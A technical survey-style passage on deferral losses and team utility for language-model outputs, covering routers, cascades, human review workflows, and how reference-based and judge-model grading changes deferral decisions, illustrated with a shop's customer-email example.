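# Defining team utility and deferral losses for open-ended language model outputs

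## Deferral, and why free text makes it hard to score

Deferral means passing a query from an AI model to a person or a stronger model instead of using the model's own answer. A deferral rule is the function that decides, for each query, whether to defer. Researchers first developed the idea for classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, and the mathematics for that case is short. Language models write free text, which makes most of the quantities in the classifier formula hard to determine.

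Suppose an online shop uses a language model to draft replies to customers' emails. A customer writes that a blender arrived with a cracked jug, and asks whether the shop can send a new jug without taking back the whole machine. The shop can send the model's draft as it is or pass the email to a member of staff. A wrong reply may lead to a refund or a lost customer, but if every email goes to staff, there is little point in having the model. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) names customer support and healthcare as settings where organisations now pair language models with human experts. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in content moderation, where a model catches the obviously prohibited posts and people decide the ambiguous ones.

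### Who gets the query, and when

The shop could also send the email to a larger model. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) covers people and larger models with one formula, as "experts" that each have a cost, and gives hallucination (fluent text that is false) as a reason for language models to defer. The values in the formula are very different for people and models. A larger model receives the same text as the smaller one, and its operator usually charges by the token (a word or piece of a word). *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) can therefore estimate the price of a call in advance from the length of the query and the model's average output. A member of staff is slower and may already have a queue.

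The person often has information that the model lacks. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years and knows things about that patient that no AI system can. This knowledge helps the patient, but the deferral rule has no access to it either, so the rule can only estimate how often doctors are right on similar-looking cases. Human answers are also harder to collect than a larger model's. Anyone can run a larger model over ten thousand old emails, whereas Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, thought it realistic to expect human answers for only a fraction of a dataset.

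A router picks which model or person will answer before any answer exists. A cascade is a sequence of models, cheapest first, in which each either answers or passes the query on. A router's decision must therefore rest on a prediction, from the email alone, of whether a model will answer well, whereas a cascade's decision can also use the model's draft, which costs money even if it is discarded. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) note in their survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, that production systems often combine the two.

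A poor answer is not in itself a reason to defer, as a small example from Dekoninck and colleagues shows. Both kinds of system should maximise estimated quality minus λ times cost, where λ is how much quality one unit of cost is worth. Suppose a cheap model has given an answer with an estimated quality of only 0.3, and a larger model would probably reach 0.6 at a further cost of 2. Continuing to the larger model adds 0.3 for quality and subtracts 2λ for cost, so the cascade stops with the poor answer at λ = 1 and continues at λ = 0.1.

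### The classification version

Before 2017, most work on this question concerned "rejection", in which a classifier may decline to answer and incurs a constant penalty c each time it does. The best policy is then to answer only when the classifier's confidence is at least 1 − c. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that a constant penalty ignores how well whoever receives the rejected case will handle it. In their example, a model that detects melanoma does badly on the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor does even worse on that kind, the model should answer even when its confidence is low. They replaced the constant with the decision-maker's own loss on the case, plus an optional penalty per deferral, and called the result learning to defer.

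Mozannar and Sontag wrote the loss in the general form that later work has mostly built on. When each mistake counts 1 and each correct answer 0 (a "0-1 loss"), and asking the human costs a fixed c, it reads:

L(r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{model wrong} + r(x) · (1{human wrong} + c) ]

Here x is the query and anything else known when the decision is made, and r(x) is the deferral rule, equal to 1 for "defer" and 0 for "let the model answer". 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over queries. The unit of c is the cost of one wrong answer, so if a human check costs $2 and a wrong label costs $20, then c = 0.1.

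The best rule takes three lines to derive. The rule may choose differently for every x, so minimising the average means picking the cheaper option on each query separately. Write m(x) for the model's chance of being right on x and h(x) for the human's. Letting the model answer has an expected loss of 1 − m(x), and deferring has an expected loss of 1 − h(x) + c. Deferring is cheaper exactly when

h(x) − c > m(x)

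that is, when the human's chance of being right, minus the cost of asking, exceeds the model's. Mozannar and Sontag proved this for c = 0. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved it with the fixed cost, for a cascade of two classifiers. If the human is always right, h(x) = 1 and the old rejection rule comes back.

In this worked example, the shop's model sorts each email into one of five departments, a simpler task than writing replies. The numbers are invented, and c = 0.10.

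| Kind of email | Model right | Human right | Human minus cost | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.88 | Model answers |
| Damaged goods | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Defer |
| Languages the staff read poorly | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Model answers |

If the three kinds are equally common, the average loss is 0.243 for the model alone, 0.273 for staff alone and 0.193 for the rule. A shop that instead defers whenever the model's confidence is below 80% defers both the damaged-goods emails, which lowers the loss by 0.15 per email, and the foreign-language emails, which raises it by 0.15 per email. Its average loss is therefore 0.243, no better than using the model alone. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe the same failure in cascades whose second model is a specialist, good on some inputs and poor on the rest.

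Some organisations have a fixed number of staff but no price for human attention. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a cap on the share of deferred queries is equivalent to some value of c, so the same rule applies.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make this comparison unprompted. The researchers gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice questions, and let each model either answer or consult an expert of stated accuracy, for a fee and a waiting penalty. A correct answer earned 1 point. By the rule above, a model should consult when its own confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus the fee and the waiting penalty. At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer earned at most −0.5, less than a wrong answer given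 alone. The models still consulted in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. In a separate task where the expert was a larger model, the researchers kept all the answers fixed and used an external rule to decide when to consult, which gained 0.180 to 0.273 points per question over the models' own choices. A version that used only each model's average accuracy did about as well, so most of the gain seems to have come from counting the fee and penalty properly, and very little from knowing which questions were hard. The models were small and mid-sized, but the results are a decent argument for writing the utility down outside the model.

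### What free text breaks

In the blender example, the shop wants to know whether the drafted reply is good enough to send, and nearly every symbol in the loss is now hard to apply.

The term 1{model wrong} assumes that someone can test whether the model's answer equals the truth. For free text, no equality test settles whether an answer is wrong. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, describes a model that computes the right dividend, writes "19,000 crore" where the reference has "Rs. 19,000 crore", and scores zero. Across 406 questions on Indian financial regulation, one of Pall's twelve models scored 75.1% under string matching and 98.0% when Pall also accepted any answer that a second language model judged correct. Pall doesn't present the higher figure as the true one. But if staff are right 95% of the time, c = 0.05, and the shop knows only averages, then it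 should send every question to staff under string matching (0.90 against 0.75) and none under the looser scoring, even though the model's answers are the same.

Estimating m(x) raises the same problem. A classifier gives each label a probability, and the largest can be used as a measure of confidence, but free text has no list of labels. Saketos and colleagues suggest sampling several answers from the model and counting how many agree, which requires a test of whether two answers are equivalent. Such a test is manageable for the mathematics problems and medical exam questions in their experiments, but much less manageable for two polite emails about a jug.

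Other queries have many acceptable answers, so a human and a model can disagree completely and both be right. Staff could offer a new jug, a partial refund or a voucher, and any of these might be fine. Chatbots get a lot of queries like this. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) filtered a large set of real conversations and kept 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones, though they were looking for open-ended queries, so the ratio doesn't show how common these are. Some mathematics problems also have many valid answers. The tests in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) include nine problems that each have several distinct correct proofs.

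Answers can also be partly good. The draft might correctly promise a new jug but leave out who pays the postage. Under a 0-1 loss, that draft is either a success or a failure. *SciPaths* (2026), a benchmark on forecasting scientific discoveries, had human annotators check its automatic grader using three labels (match, partial match and no match), then counted every partial match as a failure. That may be right for a strict benchmark, but a shop that did the same would defer a lot of emails that needed one more sentence.

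The human's answer needs a score too. In classification this takes no extra work, since the formula compares the human's label with the same truth as the model's. With free text, somebody has to grade the staff member's reply. Saketos and colleagues skip this step in their model and treat the reply as perfect. Graders can mark correct answers wrong, whether they come from people or models. A second annotator answered 44 of Pall's numerical questions, and string matching marked eight of the answers wrong. On review, all eight agreed in substance with the reference; they differed in things like currency symbols, date formats and how much working they showed. String matching would have put h(x) at 0.82 on those questions for a person who had made no real mistakes.

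The deferral cost c is also no longer constant. Choosing a department takes about as long for one email as for another, but writing a reply might take two minutes or forty. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, observe that existing methods hand over the whole output, which is wasteful if only part of it is wrong and makes the cost of deferring grow with the output's length.

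The last difficulty is that the human may not start from nothing, as Rayan and Tewari's remedy shows. In their system an expert can supply single words of the model's output, or take over from a chosen point and finish it. On news summaries and route-planning problems this gave a better trade-off between cost and accuracy than deferring everything. In a take-over workflow the human answers a deferred query from scratch, but in a review-and-repair workflow the human checks the model's draft and fixes or redoes it if it fails. A good draft then lowers the cost of deferral, while a plausible bad one might raise it. The classification loss cannot represent this, because its human term does not depend on what the model wrote. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) also gives a worked example in which a predictor that combines the model's signal with the expert's information is more accurate than any system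 that hands each case to one or the other.

### The general form

All of this still fits in one line, provided that each term may vary from query to query:

team utility = value of the final answer − human time − computation − waiting

Team utility scores the model and the human together, regardless of which one wrote the final answer. All its terms must be in the same unit, such as dollars or wrong answers avoided. The deferral loss is the negative of team utility, written as a function of the deferral rule so that it can be minimised, usually by gradient descent on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. The best rule has the same form as before: defer when the expected gain in the value of the final answer exceeds the expected extra time, computation and waiting, all measured in the common unit. This becomes the classification rule if a right answer has value 1, a wrong answer has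 value 0, and c replaces the terms for time, computation and waiting. What each term contains depends on the workflow.

Saketos and colleagues specify the waiting term. Their system has a cost for each wrong answer sent out, each review, and each period that a query spends in the queue. The best rule is to defer when the model's accuracy is below 1 − M/e, where e is the cost of an error and M is the review fee plus the extra future cost of adding one more query to the queue. If an error costs $20 and M is $2, the shop should defer drafts that are less than 90% likely to be right. On a busy Monday, M might be $8, which lowers the threshold to 60%, so drafts between 60% and 90% that would have gone to staff on Sunday go straight to the customer.

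That leaves the value of the final answer, which for free text usually comes from one of a few instruments. A judge model is a language model prompted to grade an answer or choose the better of two. A reward model is trained on human preferences between answers and gives each answer a single number. Routers, which are systems that choose between models, already use both. Moslem and Kelleher describe one router trained on human votes and a judge model's verdicts, and another that uses a reward model to pick the best of several drafts from a small model.

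A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, against which a person or a judge model grades an answer. According to *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), recent work on open-ended tasks has largely converged on judge models that score against rubrics. For the blender email, a rubric might give 5 points for promising the jug, 3 for saying who pays the postage and 2 for a delivery date. The draft that omits the postage scores 7 out of 10, or 0.70. If a staff member's reply would average 0.95 and deferring carries a penalty of 0.20 on the same scale, deferring is worth 0.75, so the email goes to staff. If two of the postage points were moved to the jug, the same draft would score 0.90 and the shop would send it.

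## Write the team's utility for the way the team works

A shop can organise the same model and the same staff in several ways, and team utility will differ even if the model's drafts and the staff's replies stay the same. Let V be the value of a good reply, L the loss from a bad one, and P the chance that the customer receives a good one. Then, on average,

team utility = V·P − L·(1 − P) − costs

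The workflow determines P and the costs. The examples below use invented numbers for emails about damaged goods. V and L are both $10. The model writes a good draft 70% of the time, and staff write a good reply 95% of the time. Writing a reply from scratch costs $4 in staff time, and checking a draft costs $1. The small model costs almost nothing to run.

### Take-over

In a take-over workflow the system decides who answers. Let m and h be the model's and the human's chances of being right, as before, and w the cost of writing a reply from scratch:

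utility if the model answers = V·m − L·(1 − m)

utility if the human takes over = V·h − L·(1 − h) − w

Taking over is worth more when h − w/(V + L) > m, which is the classification rule with c = w/(V + L). The divisor is V + L because replacing a bad reply with a good one gains V and also avoids L. For the shop, c = 4/20 = 0.20, so staff should take over when a draft has less than a 75% chance of being good.

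Nalisnick and colleagues show that this rule can miss good deferrals when the person has private information. Suppose a model diagnoses 85% of patients correctly. A doctor is right about 95% of long-standing patients and 65% of new ones, and the system cannot tell the two groups apart. If the groups are equally common, the doctor averages 80%, so the system never defers and loses ten points of accuracy on the long-standing patients. The loss disappears only if the private information never changes whether the doctor or the model is the better choice.

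### Accept-or-solve

In an accept-or-solve workflow the person sees the model's recommendation and its confidence, then either accepts the recommendation as it stands or ignores it and does the task. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied this arrangement for classifiers. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task oneself costs λ whatever the result:

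| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let a be the human's accuracy, which they assume is the same on every case, and p the model's confidence. Accepting is worth p − (1 − p)β on average, or (1 + β)p − β. Solving is worth (1 + β)a − β − λ. The −β cancels, and dividing by 1 + β shows that a rational person accepts when

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

With a = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. This is the take-over rule with V = 1, L = β and w = λ, except that the person applies it and can in principle also use what only they know.

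The formula also shows why the most accurate model need not make the best team. When the model's confidence is below the threshold, the person discards its recommendation, so its accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the team's utility. Suppose the human is always right, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, which puts the threshold at 0.75. If a model is 74% confident on every case, and right 74% of the time, the person solves every case and the team's utility is 0.5 per case. A second model is right on 95% of one half of the cases and 50% of the other half, with confidence to match. Its overall accuracy is 72.5%, but the person can accept its recommendations on the first half, for a utility of 0.9 per case, and solve the rest, for 0.5 per case, so the team averages 0.70.

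Bansal and colleagues tested whether training a classifier directly on team utility produces such models. They used two synthetic datasets and four real ones: German credit applications, FICO credit-risk records, recidivism records, and MIMIC-3 hospital records, used to predict deaths. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, first with log-loss, the usual loss for accuracy, and then on expected team utility, with a simulated human who was always right. The second method gave higher expected utility in 10 of the 12 comparisons, usually with some drop in accuracy. For logistic regression on MIMIC-3, expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points.

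These gains are weaker evidence than they look. The expected utility of an accepted recommendation is calculated from the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a model can score higher by becoming more confident, without getting more cases right. When Bansal and colleagues calculated utility from whether decisions were actually right or wrong, it fell on all four real datasets with both kinds of model, and rose only on synthetic data. On the FICO data, the retrained logistic regression became uncertain about every case, so the human solved them all and the team earned 0.5. With the original model, which was 73% accurate, the team had earned 0.575 in actual payoffs.

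The mismatch persisted when the researchers searched exhaustively over simple two-feature classifiers, so poor optimisation does not fully explain it. When the search maximised actual payoffs directly, it found classifiers that beat the log-loss ones on four of six datasets, but the gain was under 0.01 on the two real datasets among those four. The theoretical point therefore holds, but the experiments don't show that a real organisation would gain much from acting on it. The gains in expected utility also tended to shrink when mistakes were penalised more heavily, and on MIMIC-3, raising β from 1 to 5 removed the gain.

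The study had no human participants and instead simulated a human who is rational, equally accurate in all cases, and takes the model's confidence at face value. Real people mix advice with their own reasoning and change their view of a model as they use it. The researchers warn that accepting confident output without further thought can be dangerous in practice.

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, replaced the rational human with one who can lose trust in the AI. Their simulated person ignores the AI when confident. When unsure, the person follows it with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them when they are confident. On a benchmark of photographs of dog breeds and everyday objects, a standard classifier was 69.9% accurate alone and gave a team accuracy of 69.1%. A classifier trained for the team was only 65.0% accurate alone,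 but the team reached 70.9%. The best team, at 75.1%, used a pair of specialist models that together were also the most accurate AI, at 82.6%. The AI's own accuracy still helps the team a lot, and the trade-off between the two arises mainly when a single model lacks the capacity to be accurate on every case.

Current language models differ in more than accuracy. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) scored 19 models on team tasks, counting only tasks that each model could solve alone. Models of nearly equal general capability differed by up to 11 points. The models' teammates were scripts and other language models, so the result may not carry over to teams with people.

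### Review-and-repair

In a review-and-repair workflow, utility depends heavily on d, the share of bad drafts that the reviewer catches. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give formulas that, with k for the cost of checking one draft, come to

P = m + (1 − m)·d·h

costs = k + (1 − m)·d·w

The final reply is good if the draft was good, or if the reviewer caught a bad draft and wrote a good reply. The shop pays for checking every time, but pays for rewriting only when the reviewer catches a bad draft. The formula leaves out false alarms, where a reviewer rewrites a good draft. In it, every repair is also a rewrite from scratch, though the researchers give a version in which a repair costs only a fraction of w.

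With the shop's numbers, reviewing drafts beats sending them unchecked if the reviewer catches more than 22% of the bad ones, and beats writing every reply from scratch if they catch more than 44%. A shop therefore can't choose between these workflows without knowing d.

Huang and colleagues show how to estimate d from records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. A reading counted as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. Alone, the clinician was right on 45% of cases and the AI on 37%. With the AI, the clinician was right on 39% and took about a third less time. By the formula, the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. Whether the AI's help was worthwhile depends on the utility. The clinician should work alone if the difference in value between a right and a wrong reading is greater than the value of the time that about six unaided readings take. But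 the drop from 45% to 39% is two cases out of 38, so the example demonstrates the method and provides very little evidence about radiology.

A person's accuracy when working alone may also be a poor guide to how well they review. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that skill at working with AI is separable from skill at solving problems alone. People in the study improved by 16 to 24 percentage points on average when they worked with AI, and they still improved with a model that scored below the typical person. The shop should test its staff on reviewing drafts as well as on writing replies.

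### Escalation to a larger model

A deferred query can also go to a larger model, and reach a person only if that model is unsure too. The costs are then

costs = s + q·g + r·w

where s is the cost of the small model, g the cost of the larger one, q the share of queries that the larger model answers, and r the share that reaches a person. The value term is unchanged, with P averaged over everyone who might write the final answer. Every query incurs s, which should include the cost of judging whether the small model's answer is good enough.

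In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) minimise a loss of this kind: the error rate, plus a weight times computation, plus a weight times the share of queries that reach a person. They tested it on multiple-choice questions with two small Llama models, of 1 and 8 billion parameters. The larger model judged the smaller one's answers, which takes less computation than writing its own. On easy school-science questions, the best version more than doubled the accuracy gained per unit of extra computation, compared with using the larger model for everything. On two sets of medical exam questions it made no clear difference, because the confidence estimates were poor.

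Their loss counts each query that reaches a person as a tenth of an error and doesn't count the person's mistakes, so it treats the person as always right. The researchers also report that the result is sensitive to these weights, and that some choices lead to a trivial system that uses only one model.

### The same emails under each workflow

To compare the workflows, suppose the small model's confidence splits the damaged-goods emails into two equal groups. In one group 90% of the drafts are good, and in the other 50% are.

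- Take-over: the system decides from the email alone, so it cannot separate the groups and hands everything to staff.
- Accept-or-solve: staff accept the 90% drafts and write the other replies themselves.
- Review-and-repair: staff check every draft and catch 80% of the bad ones.
- Escalation: the 90% drafts go out, and the other emails go to a larger model that gets 80% of them right for $0.10 each. Since 80% is above the 75% threshold, none of these emails reach staff.

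| Workflow | Good replies | Cost per email | Team utility per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70.0% | $0.00 | $4.00 |
| Take-over | 95.0% | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| Accept-or-solve | 92.5% | $2.00 | $6.50 |
| Review-and-repair | 92.8% | $1.96 | $6.60 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.05 | $6.95 |

Take-over produces the most good replies of the four ways to defer, but the least utility. The utility ranking is sensitive to the assumed numbers. If the reviewer caught 30% of bad drafts instead of 80%, review-and-repair would be worth $4.35, less than take-over. If a bad reply cost $100 instead of $10, the same escalations would lose $6.55 per email, while take-over would still earn $0.50.

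### Suggestions that nobody asked for

Some tools put a draft in front of a person who is already doing the task. GitHub Copilot, for example, shows a programmer a piece of code when they pause typing. Reading it takes time even if the programmer rejects it, so the tool needs a rule for when to stay silent. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, define the utility of a suggestion as the time it saves:

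utility of showing = time to write unaided − time to verify − P(accept)·time to edit − P(reject)·time to write after rejecting − waiting time

The tool should show the suggestion only if this is positive. If rejecting a suggestion leaves the programmer with the same writing to do as before, the suggestion is worth showing when

P(accept) > (time to verify + waiting time) / (time to write − time to edit)

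Say a suggestion takes 1 second to arrive and 5 seconds to verify, and accepting it replaces 40 seconds of writing with 10 seconds of editing. The tool should show it if the chance that the programmer accepts it is above 6/30 = 20%.

The researchers had records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions over two weeks of ordinary work in Python. Even with this data, they could not estimate the times in the formula. Their best predictor of verification time explained 13% of the variance, barely better than guessing the median. They instead predicted only acceptance and hid the suggestions least likely to be accepted. On held-out data, this method could hide 25% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those. For about 13% of suggestions, the decision did not require generating the code.

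This evaluation used past records, so it does not show that anyone would finish their work sooner. Acceptance is hard to predict partly because it depends on what the programmer is doing at the time. In a smaller dataset from 21 programmers who labelled their own activity afterwards, using those labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%.

Maximising acceptance is also risky because it can favour short fragments, which are less likely to contain something objectionable but save hardly any time. Mozannar and colleagues took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible length, and scored each version with their acceptance model. Once the prompt included at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring version ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and it was a single token for at least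 40.

### Whose utility

The suggestion formula includes the programmer's time but has no separate term for a bug that surfaces a month later, which the programmer's employer would certainly want to count. Bansal and colleagues' formula has a term for errors, but it uses the same λ and β for the person making the decision and for the team, and in practice these can differ. With a = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, an organisation with a β of 5 wants staff to accept an answer only when confidence in it is above 82%. An employee with a β of 1 accepts answers from 65%, including those between 65% and 82% that the organisation wants the employee to work out themselves.

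Huang and colleagues separate the worker's utility from the institution's. Both have the form given at the start of this section, but the institution has its own V and L and counts only a fraction of the worker's effort. In their default example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The gap between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution counts 30% of the worker's effort. If the task takes a worker 2.5 units of effort and the worker cannot spot the AI's errors, handing everything to the AI raises the worker's utility by 1.1 and lowers the institution's by 1.85. Delegating is the better choice for this worker, so it is not a sign of carelessness or overtrust in the AI.

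A more accurate AI can even lower the institution's utility. If the task takes the same kind of worker 1 unit of effort, they do it by hand while the AI is 65% accurate but hand it over once the AI reaches 70%, and the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to 6.2. Huang and colleagues suggest rewarding workers for checking, if the institution can observe it, and find that this makes verified work more common. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that shallow code review is rational, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

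A deferral rule that leaves all this unstated can look optimal in theory and still fail because the people meant to follow it have good reasons not to. These formulas account for the customer only through what the shop loses when a reply is bad.

### Questions to answer first

Before writing a formula, the shop should be able to answer these questions:

1. Who decides whether to defer, and do they see only the email, or also the draft and the model's confidence?
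2. Does the person start from scratch or from the draft? If they start from the draft, what share of bad drafts do they catch, and how often do they rewrite good ones?
3. Which costs arise on every email, and which only on deferred ones?
4. Is the next answer final, or can a larger model or a member of staff pass the email on again?
5. Whose gains and losses count: the shop's, the staff member's, the customer's, or some mixture?
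6. Would the staff member choose to follow the resulting rule, given what they themselves gain and lose?

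## Grade answers as right or wrong with reference answers and judge models

Every utility formula above contains P, the chance that the customer receives a good reply. To estimate P, the shop has to grade past replies, and the simplest grade is pass or fail. A grader can give a false pass, accepting a wrong answer, or a false fail, rejecting a right one. False fails on the small model's drafts will lead the shop to defer emails that the small model handled well, and false fails on the larger model's answers will make deferring look less worthwhile than it is.

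Three of the four common methods need a reference, which is an answer that somebody has recorded as correct.

| Method | What it checks | Typical false passes | Typical false fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Same text, number or option letter as the reference | Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions | Right answers in another form |
| Semantic match | Same meaning as the reference | Answers that repeat a wrong reference | Right answers that the reference leaves out |
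| Judge with a reference | Correctness, with the reference as a guide | Answers that repeat a wrong reference | Right answers that are vague, or that conflict with what the judge model learned in training |
| Judge without a reference | Correctness, from the judge model's own knowledge | Fluent wrong answers | Right answers to questions that the judge model gets wrong |

### Exact match

Exact match marks many right answers as wrong, as in Pall's dividend example, but rarely accepts a wrong one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three programs that use hand-written rules to compare mathematics answers with a reference. Over 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but the programs rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder datasets. They also rejected more right answers from stronger models, because the questions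 that only strong models can solve tend to have complicated answers. Grading with these programs therefore hides part of the gain from deferring a query to a stronger model.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem. Physicists reviewed questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. On two benchmarks with rule-based graders, the grader was at fault in 88 of 130 cases. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as (√6/18)P, which is equal.

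Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem because the grader only has to compare letters, but they give credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a small model can answer 40% of the questions without guessing, a large one can answer 80%, and both choose randomly among four options on the rest. They will score 55% and 85% on average, so a 40-point difference is measured as 30 points. The options can also reveal the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question.

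### Matching the meaning of a reference

A semantic matcher is usually a language model that receives the question, the reference and the new answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same. This is often easier than judging whether an answer is right without a reference. Chandak and colleagues compared the two tasks on a small model's answers to hard mathematics problems. They measured agreement with a rule-based program's grades on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, reached 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 when it judged the answers without a reference. Multiple-choice versions of the same problems reached 0.26, mostly because of false passes. The rule-based program can make mistakes, but on two other tests, which people graded by hand, matchers agreed with people about as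 well as people agreed with each other.

Matching works best when a question has one right answer, and the researchers filtered their hand-graded questions to keep only those. The shop's emails can have several good answers, so if the reference email offers a new jug, a matcher will mark a good offer of a partial refund as wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges that see only a reference give low scores to correct answers the reference omits. Averaging several judges does not help, because they all make the same mistake. Chandak and colleagues suggest listing several correct answers for each question, which is manageable for three or four kinds of remedy but not for every way of wording an email.

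### Judges with and without a reference

A judge with a reference has more freedom than a matcher because its prompt asks whether the answer is correct and offers the reference as a guide. The reference may conflict with what the judge learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the references in four question-answering datasets with wrong ones and asked 13 judge models to grade by the new references. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy as a grader fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges' most common mistake was to mark answers that matched the new reference as wrong. GPT-5's accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 points on any dataset, so the problem may be small for current judges. It could still affect a shop whose warranty terms differ from the usual ones.

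Judge models can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge model and human raters graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The judge wrongly passed 0.9% of all answers and wrongly failed 10.8%, for instance when an answer was consistent with the facts but not specific enough. The judge therefore put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, while the human raters put it at 72.0%.

For longer texts, a source document may help a judge more than a reference answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges had to flag sentences that contained errors. When given the source article, they wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. Adding a reference raised this to 70%, although the judges also caught 93% of the real errors, up from 84%. The shop might therefore do better to give the judge its returns policy than a sample reply.

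Without a reference or a source, the verdict depends on the judge model's own knowledge. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that judges are better at confirming right answers than at spotting wrong ones. Having the judge answer the question first helped it catch wrong answers when its own answer was right, but made it mark more right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. So a judge without a reference is least reliable on questions that are hard for it, and a small model should hand over many of those questions.

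### How the grader changes the gain from a larger model

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) measured how much the choice of grader affects deferral between models. They ran 51,689 queries through four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model, giving 206,756 query-model pairs. The queries came from six public datasets: chat conversations (ShareGPT), instructions (Alpaca), medical exam questions (MedQA), questions on many academic subjects (MMLU), and two small sets of programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP).

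A judge model scored every answer 0 (wrong or unhelpful), 1 (partly right or incomplete) or 2 (right and complete), and only a 2 counted as a success. The researchers imply that the judge was not given the official answers. MMLU and MedQA are multiple choice, so on these datasets the researchers also compared the letter each model chose with the official one.

| Dataset and grader | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain |
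|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
| MMLU, exact match | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA, judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
| MedQA, exact match | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

Suppose each call to the largest model carries the same penalty as 0.20 wrong answers. The MMLU questions should then stay with the smallest model under the judge's scores, but all go to the largest under exact match. If the penalty is 0.45, the MedQA questions should go to the largest model under the judge's scores, but stay with the smallest under exact match.

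The judge understates the gain from the smallest to the largest model on MMLU and overstates it on MedQA because its errors differ between the two models. On MMLU, it scored the smallest model 11 points below exact match and the largest 24 points below, which reduced the gain by 13 points. On MedQA, it scored the smallest model 5 points too low and the largest 5.5 points too high, which increased the gain by about 10 points.

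Garg and Sagtani think that on MMLU the judge marked down correct answers that were terse or oddly presented, while on MedQA it gave full marks to confident, well-organised medical prose that ended with the wrong answer letter. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by rewriting the answers in another style. It also does not explain why good prose would help the larger models on MedQA but not on MMLU.

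Length limits may be part of the reason. The researchers capped answers at 256 tokens on MMLU, which cut off 65% of them, and at 512 on MedQA, which cut off 57%. The judge usually scored unfinished answers 0 or 1, even if the model had already found the right option. Garg and Sagtani recommend limits that cut off fewer than 5% of answers.

Answer format mainly affects exact match. The program could not find a letter in 12.4% of the smallest model's MMLU answers and 5.4% of the largest model's. Most of these answers had hit the length limit, and some were prose that never named an option. The researchers excluded all of them from the exact-match scores. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain to about 31 points on MMLU and 42 on MedQA, so the judge's scores would still understate one gain and overstate the other.

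The judge also marked all four models wrong on 17% of the queries. A deferral system that relied on these scores might send all of those queries to a person. But when the researchers gave 1,155 of them to DeepSeek-V3, it solved 47% of the MMLU questions and 36% of the MedQA questions.

### Why the routers always chose the smallest model

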